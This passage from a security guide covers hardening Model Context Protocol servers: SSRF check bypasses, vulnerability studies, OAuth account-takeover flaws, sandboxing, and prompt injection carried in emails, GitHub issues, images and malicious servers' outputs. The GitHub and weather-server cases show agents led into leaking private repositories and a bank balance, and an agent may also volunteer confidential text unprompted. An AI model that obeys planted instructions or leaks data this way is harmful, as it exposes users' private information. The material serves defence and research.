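if (is_ip_private(target.hostname))
  throw new Error("Potentially dangerous");
await fetch(args.url);
```

The check refuses `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://192.168.1.1`, the addresses a developer would probably try. But a user commented under the patch that the check was minimal and had inherited every bypass of the project it came from.

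The *markdownify mcp Report*, a public write-up, documents two ways around the check for private addresses. First, the function `is_ip_private` recognises private addresses written as numbers but doesn't look up names, so it allows `localhost`, which means the same machine as 127.0.0.1, and any domain that an attacker has pointed at a private address. Second, `fetch` follows redirects automatically, so an attacker can submit a harmless public page that passes the check and then redirects to an internal one.

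The bypass was assigned its own identifier, CVE-2025-65512, in December 2025, and Snyk lists no fixed version for it. Yet the GCVE (2025) database record for the original flaw, which its publishers revised in August 2026, lists only versions before 1.0.0 as affected. Someone who checked only that record would upgrade to 1.0.0 and reasonably assume the problem was fixed.

Another developer's server had the same gap a year later. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026), the page-reading tool of mcp-searxng checked the host name against a list of forbidden names and addresses without resolving it to an IP address.

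A correct check has to examine the address that the server will actually connect to, every time it connects. *Safe Fetch MCP Server*, the documentation of a tool built for this purpose, gives the steps, which look like this in outline:

```python
for _ in range(5):
    host = http_host(url)              # http or https only
    address = look_up(host)            # one lookup
    if not is_public(address):
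        raise ValueError("address not permitted")
    reply = get_from(address, url)     # no automatic redirects
    if not reply.is_redirect:
        return reply.text
    url = reply.redirect_url           # check the new address too
raise ValueError("too many redirects")
```

The server must connect to the address it checked, because the owner of a domain can point it to a different address between the check and a second lookup. The function `is_public` must also recognise private addresses in every notation. The Safe Fetch documentation mentions a server that missed 127.0.0.1 when written in IPv6 format.

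The warning sign for a reviewer is a check on the URL's text followed by a normal fetch of the same URL. The fetch does its own DNS lookup and usually follows redirects, and the check covers neither.

### Which flaws people have reported

Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. They took 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database, as it stood in February 2026, and 18 from problem reports in 100 popular GitHub projects.

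| Type | Cases | Taint-style? |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | Yes |
| Path traversal | 9 | Yes |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | No |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | No |
| SSRF | 3 | Yes |
| Code injection | 2 | Yes |
| SQL injection | 2 | Yes |

In 43 of the 53 cases (81%), untrusted input reached a sensitive operation unchecked. An attacker triggers 40 of the 53 through a tool call and the other 13 when the server registers its tools.

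Command injection makes up half of the list, but in the same researchers' survey of 1,856 tools, only 5.0% were mainly for running terminal commands. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of these flaws are in tools that people don't usually think of as running commands, such as bytebot's file-writing tool. A developer who is careful only with the obviously dangerous tools will miss them.

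The exact shares deserve less weight, because researchers report what they look for, and command injection is fairly easy to search for automatically. Sorting the reports also takes judgement. Two studies searched the public catalogue for the same term up to the same month. Shi and colleagues found 116 records and kept 35, all concerning servers. He and colleagues found 119 and kept 24, of which only 11 concerned servers. The studies agree that the main cause is insufficient input validation, which He and colleagues blame for 18 of their 24 cases. This is not independent confirmation, because both studies drew on much the same records.

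### Does a real agent pass the harmful value on?

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to test whether agents ever send the arguments that trigger flaws in server code, since a flaw would matter less if they never did. They ran it on 39,884 open-source server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

VIPER-MCP first searches a server's source code for routes from a tool's parameter to a dangerous function with no recognised check along the way. The search covers command injection, path traversal and SSRF. After VIPER-MCP identifies the tool a route belongs to, a language model writes four differently worded requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value. Each request goes to an agent connected to a running copy of the server, with code added to record every use of the dangerous functions. VIPER-MCP scores the attempts and revises the best one, reframing the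 task if the agent chose the wrong tool, or changing the value if the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't reach the dangerous function.

Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, counting a flaw only when the attack had a visible effect. When they published in May 2026, 67 of the servers had CVE numbers.

The agent often hindered attacks by changing the arguments it sent to the server. With context-sync, it kept "correcting" the malicious path by escaping the quotation mark that the attack needed, and the attack took eight rounds to succeed. With lanhu-mcp, it replaced the hostile text with an ordinary project number, and the attack took five rounds. A developer who tried one hostile request by hand would probably have seen it fail and concluded that the server was safe. But the server had no protection of its own, so the attack succeeded once a persistent attacker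 got a hostile argument past the model.

The attack text in these tests was the user's own request to the agent. The results therefore don't measure how often the same values would get through if they came from an email or a web page, where the model might be more or less likely to reject them.

VIPER-MCP is also somewhat less accurate than its results suggest. It found 120 of 130 servers with known flaws and raised no false alarms on 130 clean ones, but 67 of the flawed servers were its own earlier discoveries. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that the program doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so the misses presumably all fall among the other 63 servers. Its detection rate on flaws discovered by others would then be 53 out of 63, or 84%. That is still far better than the rate for a Cisco scanner, which caught 35 of the 130 flawed servers and wrongly flagged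 32 clean ones. The Cisco scanner judges servers largely by their tool descriptions and metadata, but only a server's code shows whether it checks its arguments.

### When a check fails anyway

The Doris developers validated a great deal but forgot one parameter, and other developers will make the same mistake. What a server can reach therefore matters once an attacker gets past its checks. Under the principle of least privilege, the server gets only the access its job requires.

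*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts what MCP servers can access without changing their code. Each server comes with a manifest, a short list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves the specific folders and web addresses. The server then runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine, which blocks all other access.

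A test of the container used a server written to steal the user's private login key. Without restrictions, the server succeeded. Blocking the network stopped it from sending the key, though it could still read it, and restricting file access as well stopped it from reading the key. The container added at most a few hundred milliseconds to start-up and under a millisecond to each operation, too little to notice next to the time a model takes to answer.

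Writing the manifest takes some work, and Bühler and colleagues had language models draft it from the source code. They report that developers found 80.9% of the drafts correct. That figure is based on 21 clear verdicts, because most of the 96 projects they contacted never replied. In a comparison with 48 hand-written manifests, the drafts matched on 96.5% of the individual entries.

The container failed to stop a SQL injection attack on a server for the messaging service WeChat, because the attack used only the server's legitimate access to its database. The container also failed to stop a poisoned description that redirected cryptocurrency payments, because the payments still went through a permitted service. A sandbox limits which resources a server can use, but not how the server uses them. For databases, the restricted account described earlier fills part of this gap.

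Markdownify needs a different rule because its users want to open any public page, which a list of approved sites would prevent. The machine's firewall can block connections from the server to private addresses and the metadata endpoint, with exceptions for any internal services the server needs. The firewall checks the actual destination of each connection, so misleading host names and redirects can't bypass it, provided the rules also cover IPv6. This is probably the most useful step for anyone still running Markdownify.

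A container also protects only what is outside it. Bytebot already ran in one, but its commands had administrator rights there, so the attacker could take over everything inside.

### Repairing `send_message`

The repaired function goes with the stricter schema from the previous section:

```python
CHANNELS = {"#office": "C101", "#sales": "C102", "#support": "C103"}

@tool
def send_message(channel: str, text: str):
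    """Post text to one of the company's internal chat channels."""
    if channel not in CHANNELS:
        raise ToolError("Channel not permitted.")
    if len(text) > 2000:
        raise ToolError("Text too long.")
    chat.post(CHANNELS[channel], text)
    return "sent"
```

`CHANNELS` is the allowlist, and it also maps each name to the chat system's internal ID. The model's own string never reaches the chat system, so it doesn't matter how that system treats capital letters, stray spaces or look-alike characters, and nobody can divert messages by giving an old channel name to a new channel.

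The function refuses an unknown channel. If a developer tried to make it more helpful by falling back to #office, a failed attack or a mistake by the model would show somebody's private mail to the whole office. The error messages are fixed text because repeating the rejected value would put the attacker's words in the model's context a second time.

A sandbox would add little here, because the attacker's channel and #office belong to the same chat service at the same network address, so a firewall can't tell them apart. But if the company gives the server a chat account that belongs only to the three permitted channels and cannot join others, the chat service will reject a post to the attacker's channel even if a later edit breaks the check.

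Neither measure tells the server who is calling it, so outsiders can still post to #office.

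## Deciding who may call the server and with what authority

The developer can keep outsiders from using the office server either by preventing them from connecting to it or by requiring callers to authenticate. Preventing the connection is much easier to get right.

### Local or remote

If one person uses the server on one laptop, stdio is enough. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, stdio servers should skip the protocol's login procedure and take any credentials they need, such as a mail password, from the environment (settings supplied at start-up).

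Some developers still run servers over HTTP on a laptop, and for a long time the developer kits did little to stop web pages from reaching such servers by DNS rebinding. The official Python kit left its protection off by default until version 1.23.0, according to OSV's vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026). The official Go and Rust kits had the same gap before their versions 1.4.0, as OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) and RustSec report. Another Go kit, mcp-go, had the gap until version 0.56.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026). Before that version, it did not check the `Host` header, which names the site the browser thinks it is visiting. In a rebinding attack the header contains the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only `localhost` there can refuse the request.

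The Python fix turns on protection automatically only when the server binds to `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`, a condition developers could easily miss. The office server binds to `0.0.0.0`, so upgrading the kit would not protect it.

The Model Context Protocol's security guide recommends that local HTTP servers also require a token or use a Unix domain socket, a channel that other machines can't reach.

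### A shared key or a personal login

A server that several people share has to identify them. The quick way is a static key, a long secret string that the client sends with every request. This works for one user or one script. But if ten employees share a key, the server can't tell them apart, and cancelling the key locks out all ten.

OAuth is the standard behind buttons such as "Connect your Google account". The user logs in with a service they already trust, and that service gives the client an access token. The token lets the client act for that user, within stated limits, until it expires.

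OAuth in MCP assumes that a person is present to approve the request in a browser. According to the protocol's November 2026 roadmap, callers are increasingly agents working for absent users, and existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. A nightly job may therefore still need a key, but it should have a key of its own that permits only that job.

### The login, step by step

Suppose the company moves the office server to `https://tools.example.com/mcp`. Under the current specification, a client connects like this:

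1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status code 401 and points to a metadata document.
2. The client reads there which authorization server handles logins. This may be the company's login service or part of the tool server itself.
3. The client obtains a client ID, by which the authorization server will know it.
4. The client invents a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The link contains a hash of the secret, the client ID, the permissions it wants and the address of the tool server. It also contains a redirect URI, the address to which the answer should go.
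5. The user logs in and approves the request on a consent page.
6. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect URI with a short-lived code.
7. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which compares the secret with the hash and returns an access token.
8. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the tool server checks that the token is valid, unexpired and issued for this server.

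The secret in steps 4 and 7 is part of a technique called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. PKCE doesn't help if the attacker wrote the link in step 4, because the attacker also chose the secret.

Whoever receives the code in step 6 can often act as the user's client, so most attacks on this procedure try to get the code sent to the wrong address.

MCP differs from ordinary OAuth at step 3. Normally a developer registers an application by hand with each service, but an MCP client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of. Dynamic client registration (DCR) lets the client register itself by sending a name and a redirect URI to a public endpoint, which returns an ID at once. If nobody checks these details, an attacker can register a client called "Office Assistant" with a redirect URI the attacker controls.

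The newer method, client ID metadata documents, uses a web address as the client's ID. The authorization server fetches the document at that address to get the client's name and redirect URIs. An attacker can publish such a document too, but only at an address they control. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) lists two weaknesses. One program on a laptop can still impersonate another if both use `localhost` as their redirect address. The authorization server also has to fetch addresses that strangers supply, so it needs the same SSRF checks as Markdownify.

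A company with one assistant needs neither method. It can register that assistant by hand and leave self-registration off.

### What each caller may do

A valid token identifies the caller to the office server. OAuth uses scopes, which are named permissions such as `mail:read` or `chat:post`, to define what the caller may do. If a token lacks the scope for a call, the server should reply with status code 403 and name the missing scope so the client can ask the user for it. The office server could start with `mail:read` alone, so the user must approve posting when the assistant first tries it.

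A scope such as `mail:read` doesn't limit whose mail a caller may read. `read_mail` takes a message ID, and a shared server might fetch messages through one administrator account that can open every mailbox. Any employee with `mail:read` could then read the director's mail by passing the ID of one of the director's messages. The server has to take the user's identity from the verified token and search only that user's mailbox. It should not accept a user name as an argument, because the model writes the arguments.

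Handles need the same care. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that keeps something between calls, such as a half-written draft, gives the model a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The security guide forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Because the handle is in the model's context, an injected instruction could also make the model send it elsewhere.

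### Whose authority the server uses

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority for the wrong person. The office server is a confused deputy because it uses the administrator account.

Delegated authorization avoids this. The office server becomes an OAuth client of the mail service, each employee approves access to their own mailbox, and the server stores a separate mail token for each of them. The mail service will then refuse a request for somebody else's message even if the office server fails to check.

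Developers can skip the second login by forwarding the token that the client sent. This shortcut, called token passthrough, is unsafe. Suppose an employee gave a holiday-planning app a token for the mail service. Anyone who steals that token from the app can present it to the office server, which forwards it and returns the employee's mail. Even a legitimate client can send its token directly to the mail service, bypassing every check and rate limit in the office server. The specification therefore requires a server to reject tokens issued for other services and to use a separate token for each service behind it.

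### One-click account takeover

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes a problem that delegated authorization creates. The company tested 660 authorization servers and found that only 27 let unknown clients register. To put an MCP server in front of a service that doesn't allow this, developers made the MCP server a go-between. It lets any MCP client register with it, but uses a single client ID, registered by hand, with the service. The service therefore can't tell one MCP client from another.

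Many services remember that a user has approved a client and don't ask again. An attacker can exploit this by registering a client with the tool server, using their own redirect URI, and sending the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service recognises the tool server's ID, which the user has already approved, and skips its consent page. The tool server then sends the authorisation code to the attacker.

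The natural repair is for the tool server to show its own consent page for each new client. The payments company Square had one, but its server didn't check that the browser which approved that page was the browser which finished the login. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker registers a client and approves it on the tool server's consent page, in the attacker's own browser.
2. The tool server redirects the attacker to Square's login service. The attacker copies that link instead of following it.
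3. The victim, who has used the Square tool server before, clicks the link. Square remembers the earlier approval and shows no consent page.
4. The victim's browser returns to the tool server, which looks up the client that started the request and sends the code to the attacker.

The attacker could then exchange the code for a token and use it to access the victim's Square account, including transaction history and bank account details.

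To prevent this, the tool server has to check that the browser completing the login is the one in which the user approved the first page. After the user approves, the server stores a random value in a cookie in that browser and puts the same value in the request's `state` parameter, which comes back with the response. If the returning browser doesn't have the matching cookie, the server rejects the login. The server must not set the cookie before the user approves, because a link from the attacker could then put the cookie in the victim's browser without the victim's approval.

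Square's team had already responded to a report of the problem by restricting the redirect URIs that new clients could register. Clients registered earlier kept their old URIs, so the attack still worked through them.

A second company, which Obsidian doesn't name, had no consent page. Its server wrote the client's redirect URI into the `state` parameter, so an attacker only had to change that URI and send the victim the link. The server also used token passthrough, and its token contained the victim's access key, so the attacker could call the company's main API directly.

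Obsidian also got past the cookie check on the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, by planting the attacker's cookie in the victim's browser. This attack requires control of a Wix subdomain. The researchers simulated that control on their own machine, but a real attacker would have to find another flaw first to gain it. Browsers block the attack if the cookie's name starts with `__Host-`.

Obsidian reported its findings in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September.

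### Logins on the public internet

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined how common such flaws are. They sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static key.

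Most of the open servers the researchers looked into were tests or demonstrations, so their share is less alarming than it looks. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The total is also a count of network addresses, some of which lead to the same service. In a group of 1,118 that the researchers later cleaned by hand, about a third were duplicates.

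They then tested 119 OAuth servers for nine types of flaw and found at least one in every server.

| Flaw | What the server gets wrong | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Anyone can register a client with any redirect URI | 114 |
| PKCE downgrade | Accepts logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | Doesn't show the user the redirect URI | 72 |
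| Open redirect | Accepts a redirect URI that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Blind client trust | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | Requires PKCE from clients but omits it towards the service behind | 12 |
| Nested context pollution | Keeps the client's redirect URI in `state`, where an attacker can change it | 7 |
| Code replay | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |
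| Weak state | Uses a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, although the paper reports 325 confirmed flaws.

The 100% failure rate is due in large part to how the researchers chose the servers. Their method needed automatic registration, so they started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised DCR. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, and 7 that behaved abnormally. They couldn't test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The remaining 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers. All of them let strangers register, which the most common flaw exploits, and the selection left out many servers with restricted access. The result is therefore strong evidence about servers that let anyone register, but not about OAuth servers in general.

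Severity also varies widely. After a malicious registration, the attacker still needs the victim to open a link and, in most cases, approve a request the victim didn't start. A careful user could notice an unfamiliar address on the consent page, if the page showed it. The paper doesn't report how many servers had both flaws, but the individual counts were 114 and 72 out of 119, so at least 67 servers, more than half of those tested, must have let an attacker register any address without showing it to the user.

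The PKCE figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on a document server in which the attacker changes the redirect URI in a link and removes PKCE, and they present both flaws as necessary for the takeover. But an attacker who writes the link can base the PKCE challenge on their own secret, so the open redirect would probably have been enough. Servers should require PKCE, as the paper recommends, but this wouldn't stop attacks that begin with a crafted link.

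The team stopped before taking over real accounts and ran complete attacks only in controlled environments. Nine of the flaws received CVE identifiers, seven of them for open registration, one for the document server and one for the exposed customer database.

### What the specification has required

The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. The March 2025 revision added one (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It recommended DCR and described a tool server that logs users in through another service, the design Obsidian attacked (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It required servers to validate redirect URIs but not to ask for consent for each client. The protocol deprecated DCR sixteen months later (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer who followed the March 2025 advice may therefore be running the kind of server that did so badly in Zhou and colleagues'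 tests.

The later changes come from the changelogs for June 2025 (Model Context Protocol (2025)), November 2025 (Model Context Protocol (2025)) and July 2026.

| Revision | What it added | What a system built to it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing on authorization | Any standard login |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for all clients | A check that each token was issued for this server |
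| June 2025 | That check, a duty on clients to name the server a token is for, and a security guide | Metadata documents and the detailed guidance on consent |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents as a recommended method, requests for extra scopes when needed, and an updated guide | A check on which authorization server sent the answer |
| July 2026 | That check, and a ban on reusing client credentials with another authorization server | |

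The client is responsible for the last check, which protects clients that use several authorization servers. One of those servers may be malicious and try to obtain a code that an honest one issued.

Old versions stay in use for a long time. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one. Obsidian found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported metadata documents. DCR still works under the July 2026 revision, which will stay current until the next one, planned for 30 March 2027.

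Authorization is optional in both the March 2025 revision of the specification and the current one, although Zhou and colleagues write that OAuth became mandatory in March 2025. A remote server with no login can therefore still conform to the specification. Authenticating all connections and binding local servers to 127.0.0.1 are only recommendations, marked "SHOULD". Servers must check the `Origin` header, but this stops only web pages, because a script can leave the header out. The rules on validating tokens and never forwarding them apply only once a developer has chosen to support authorization.

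### The office server with a login

The simplest fix is to give each employee a local copy of the server that runs over stdio and can open only that employee's mailbox. If the company prefers one shared server, it can manually register its assistant with its login service. An official extension, which Model Context Protocol describes as stable, lets administrators grant access centrally, so employees don't have to authorize each server separately.

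```python
@tool
def read_mail(id: str, caller: Caller):
    """Read one message, with its attachments."""
    caller.require_scope("mail:read")
    mailbox = open_mailbox(mail_tokens[caller.user_id])
    mail = mailbox.fetch(id)
    return [mail.text] + mail.images

serve_http(host="127.0.0.1", port=8000, login=company_login)
```

The server rejects any request without a valid token and fills in `caller` from the token. `caller` doesn't appear in the input schema, so the model can't set it. `mail_tokens` holds the separate token that each employee granted for their own mailbox. A web proxy on the same machine receives the encrypted traffic from outside and passes it to the server, so the server can stay on 127.0.0.1.

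`send_message` has a similar check for `chat:post` and still uses the restricted chat account from the previous section. Because that account belongs to the server, the chat service can't identify which employee requested a message, so the server has to record the employee's identity.

A reviewer with permission to test such a server can learn a lot from a few requests:

- Call a tool from another machine without a token. The server should answer 401. Reading the configuration isn't enough, as the 32 servers that advertised OAuth but needed no login show.
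- Send a request with an unfamiliar website in the `Origin` header. The server should answer 403. For a local server, repeat this with an unfamiliar `Host`.
- Present an expired token, then a valid one issued for a different service. The server should refuse both.
- Log in as one test user and ask for another test user's message by its ID. Do the same with any handles the server issues.
- Follow the incoming token through the code. If it appears in a request to another service, the server is passing tokens through.
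- If the server allows DCR, register a client with an unusual redirect URI. The server should refuse it or show the address clearly on the consent page.
- For a server that logs users in through another service, approve the consent page in one browser and finish the login in another. The server should reject the result.
- After any change to the registration rules, look through the clients that registered earlier and delete those that break the new rules.

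## Handling tool outputs and passing data from one tool to another

With the login in place, the office server opens only the mailbox of the employee the call is for. But anyone can send that employee mail, so `read_mail` returns whatever strangers have written, and the model reads it in the same context as the user's request.

Developers can miss this because they think of trust as a property of servers. The company wrote the office server, so its output seems safe. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists support tickets, emails, calendar events, issue trackers, pull requests and shared documents as places where an outsider can plant instructions without any access to the agent. In its example, a customer's support ticket asks for logs from every data warehouse the agent can reach, supposedly to help with debugging. A human support worker would find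 that request odd, but an agent whose job is to resolve tickets may treat it as part of the ticket.

A developer should ask who can write the text each tool returns. A tool that returns one number from a company database leaves an outsider almost no room to insert an instruction, and it also limits how much data an attacker can extract. Errico and colleagues recommend such narrow tools, for example one that looks up a month's revenue, over a general tool that runs any SQL query.

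### One leak, call by call

The carelessly built office server from the beginning accepts free text for `channel`. Suppose the attacker has joined #visitors, a channel open to guests, and sent message 4812 to the user. The message announces a new delivery date and also asks for the previous message to be sent to #visitors. The user asks the assistant to summarise 4812 for the office.

| Call | Result | Why the call looks normal by itself |
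|---|---|---|
| `read_mail("4812")` | The attacker's request enters the model's context | The user asked for this message |
| `read_mail("4811")` | A confidential price offer enters the context | Users may read their own mail |
| `send_message("#visitors", ...)` | The whole offer appears where the attacker can read it | Both arguments are valid strings |
| `send_message("#office", ...)` | The office gets its summary | The user asked for this too |

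The last call makes the leak hard to notice, because the user gets exactly what they wanted.

The `send_message` call to #visitors is an example of P3, cross-tool forwarding, because nothing cut the text down or checked where it was going. The repaired `send_message` checks the destination but not the text's contents. It would reject #visitors with an error, but the model might then try #office, and the price offer would reach every colleague in that channel. The offer would no longer be confidential, even though the attacker would get nothing.

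Sensitive data can leak without an attacker. Errico and colleagues warn that a helpful agent may disclose it because it seems useful for the task. If message 4812 includes a long quoted thread, the model may put a confidential discount from that thread into an otherwise good summary. `read_mail` could leave out quoted threads and attachments unless the user needs them, which would reduce both accidental leaks and those caused by an attacker.

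### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May 2025 demonstration of the same pattern with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read and change code repositories. The researchers used an account with several private repositories and one public one, a small Pacman game. They filed an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, where anyone can file one.

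The issue contained nothing that looked like an attack. According to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker praised the project, complained that its author was too little known, and asked for a new chapter based on the README files of all the author's repositories. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue and the private repositories, then opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request named private projects and included the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

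No tool malfunctioned; the GitHub server fetched issues, read files and opened pull requests for a user who was entitled to do all three. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. *MCP-38* describes the case as a file reader chained to a network tool, but in Invariant Labs' account the GitHub server supplied all three elements, so a rule against combining servers would not have stopped the attack.

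Invariant Labs conclude that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub alone could not solve the problem with server-side patches. The second claim is too strong. In December 2025, GitHub added a Lockdown mode to the server, which hides public-repository issues written by people who lack permission to change the code (GitHub, 2025). This would have kept the attacker's issue from the model. However, it would also have hidden every genuine bug report from an outsider, and the user had asked the agent to read the bug reports, so GitHub can stop the attack only by making the server less useful.

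The report describes one successful attack on demonstration repositories and gives no number of attempts, so it shows that the leak was possible but not how likely it was. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that the security company Noma had carried out a similar attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a newer feature that runs agents automatically on repositories. One public issue led the agent to copy private data into a public comment. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* relays the researchers' view that no code fix exists, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. Both can be true, since an owner can stop giving private access to a workflow that reads public issues, even without a code fix.

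### When another server supplies the text

A malicious server can put instructions in its tools' outputs as well as in their descriptions. Errico and colleagues built a remote server with two tools, one that returned software documentation and worked properly, and one that accepted feedback. When an agent sent feedback, the server returned a thank-you message with a false claim that the company's IT department needed more information, including the full contents of configuration files that often hold passwords. The message instructed the agent to gather these with its other tools and send them as further feedback.

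The remote server can't open the user's files, so it needs the agent to call a trusted file server, which receives an ordinary request from the proper client. Pinning doesn't help because outputs are supposed to differ from call to call, so there is no approved copy to compare them with. Errico and colleagues don't report how often agents complied.

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) used a weather server to steal a bank balance. They built the server by adding fewer than 25 lines to an example from the Model Context Protocol's documentation. They put their instructions in a prompt template, which is text that the server supplies for starting a task and that reaches the model much as a tool output does. The template told the agent to check the user's bank balance so that it could fit its weather advice to their budget, for instance by suggesting a bus instead of a taxi. The agent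 called a legitimate server for the bank Monzo, got a balance of £1,469.36, and passed it to a second tool on the weather server, which sent it to the researchers.

The bank server's tool only read data, and developers often regard read-only tools as safe. Its author could not have known that another server on the same host could send that data out.

Such combinations are easy to assemble from ordinary servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and confirmed 487 that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out. Of these servers, 370 had at least one such tool, but only two had all three kinds. A reviewer who checked each server separately for all three would therefore approve almost all of them, yet a user who installed three approved servers could still have every kind.

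The count of two is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed outside accounts that the researchers had trouble getting. They also classed only 3 of 54 communication and email servers as bringing in outside text, although any tool that reads mail does so.

With automatic execution, nine of the ten tested chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, though only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. In a separate test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked data, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did. A server's author doesn't choose the model, so the server has to be safe even with models that leak data easily.

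### Text inside images

Suppose the developer adds a filter to `read_mail` that searches each message for suspicious instructions. The function also returns `mail.images`, and the filter cannot match words in a picture because it receives only encoded pixels. The words become readable only when the model or a text-recognition program processes the picture. This is P4, image-to-tool leakage. If the developer logs only text, the record will show a harmless message saying "see attached", followed by an unexplained post to an unfamiliar channel.

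The routing study by Hao and Tan isolates this step because the attacker's channel name appeared only in the image, where a filter on the email's text could not have caught it. The agent sent a message in all ten runs. The message's destination was the attacker's channel in all five runs on the careless server and in none of the five on the hardened one.

Five clean runs are too few to pin down the success rate, which could still be as high as about 45% (the one-sided 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The evidence that the two servers differ is much stronger. If hardening had made no difference, the probability that all five successes would fall on the careless server by chance would be only 1 in 252.

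The 45% figure also doesn't account for what a reviewer can learn from the code. A working allowlist rejects unlisted channels every time, and reading the check is better evidence that it works than a few more runs. The uncertainty matters more for anything the code doesn't enforce, such as whether the model puts private text into a message to a permitted channel. Hao and Tan's results show where the messages went but not what they contained.

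A developer can reduce the risk by returning only the names of attachments and opening an image through a separate tool when the task needs it. This would be slower for users who regularly process scanned invoices. Extracting and filtering the text first also helps, but the model may read something in the image that the extraction program missed.

### What each control stops and what it costs

A server's developer sees only that server's tools, while whoever runs the host, or a gateway between the host and its servers, can see how the tools combine. The choice of control therefore depends partly on who has to apply it.

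| Control | Who can apply it | What users lose | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed destinations | The sink's author | Messages to anyone new | Private text sent to a permitted place |
| Separating reading from sending | The host, or an author who owns both tools | Immediate sending | Private text in a permitted kind of message |
| Tracking where data came from | The host or a gateway, with labels for each source | Harmless public messages from an agent that may read private data | Data with missing or wrong labels |
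| Filtering | The author of the source or sink, or a gateway | Outsiders' text, or some legitimate content | Whatever the filter fails to recognise |
| Human approval | Usually the host | Time and attention | Calls that users approve without reading |

Fixed destinations are the best place for a server author to start. They work the same way whether the instruction came from an email, an image or another server, because checking the destination doesn't require recognising an attack. They suit a chat tool with three channels but not a tool that controls a web browser, which is useful because it can visit any site.

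**Separating reading from sending** prevents an agent that reads untrusted text from making external changes itself. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the agent has read-only permissions, and a separate gateway records the changes the agent requests. GitHub's *Example* for repository maintenance explains that the owner must declare each permitted kind of change in advance, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds secret removal and limits on volume. The July 2026 leak still occurred in the product that uses this design, presumably because public comments were permitted and permitting them doesn't restrict their content.

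**Tracking where data came from** addresses that gap. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that gives data separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. An agent may read a private repository only if the agent's own secrecy label already includes that repository. Under the full rules, it may then write only to places whose labels also include the repository, which rules out public issues. The rule has to cover everything the agent writes, because the model can paraphrase and nobody can tell which source a sentence came from. An agent with permission to read one private repository therefore can't post even a harmless remark in public.

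GitHub Next enforces the trust labels but so far only records the secrecy labels, and it acknowledges that the system can't yet prevent leaks between repositories. Each new data source also needs a component to label its contents.

Invariant Labs proposed a cruder rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped their attack, but it would also prevent a programmer from using the agent to compare two repositories.

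**Filtering** can be based on content or author. GitHub's server now removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues by default, with little effect on users. This would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, which used an issue written in plain, readable text. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) also added a filter at the sink. It scans the arguments of calls that involve public repositories and blocks calls containing secrets such as passwords, but it isn't designed to catch other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

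Lockdown mode filters text by author, without evaluating the content. GitHub lists issue triage and spam detection among the jobs for which owners may have to turn the mode off, and in those jobs an agent reads mostly strangers' text. GitHub Next's version is less strict because a maintainer can approve an individual issue from an outsider with a label or a thumbs-up.

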